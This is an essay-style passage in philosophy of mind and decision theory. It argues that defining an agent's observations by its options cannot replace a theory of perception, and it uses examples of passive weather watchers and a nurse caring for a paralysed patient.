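*Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, a forum post, examines the idea that knowledge is whatever prepares a system to act well. It describes a computer that gathers knowledge before taking an irreversible action. As it does so, the computer commits itself more and more to particular states of the world, and it performs well only if the world turns out to be in one of them. The idea fits a machine with a task ahead of it, but a weather watcher learns about the clouds with no action to prepare for.

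### Inputs without a theory of experience

Garrabrant can reply to the weather watchers that he was defining an agent's inputs, not describing experience. An engineer can list a program's inputs without saying whether the program sees anything, and a decision theorist can likewise define an agent's inputs without explaining experience. A weather watcher cannot act, so it has no choices that could depend on the clouds, and seeing them makes no difference to what it should do.

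The reply works, but anyone who accepts it must give up the strongest reading of the claim, that observing in the ordinary sense consists in having such choices. "Observe" becomes a technical term, so the passive watcher is not a counterexample, just as a motionless person pushing against a wall is not a counterexample to the physicist's definition of work. Accepting the reply also means accepting that the account cannot replace a theory of perception. We still need facts about eyes, windows and brains to explain why an agent has the options it has, and D.F.'s doctors learned little from her options until they asked which pathways produced them.

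A person's experience can also matter to someone else's decisions. A nurse is deciding whether to open the shutters for a woman who can neither move nor direct her thoughts. If the woman can see, she might enjoy watching the street. The nurse's decision should depend on whether she can see, and a complete table of her own options would not help him find out.
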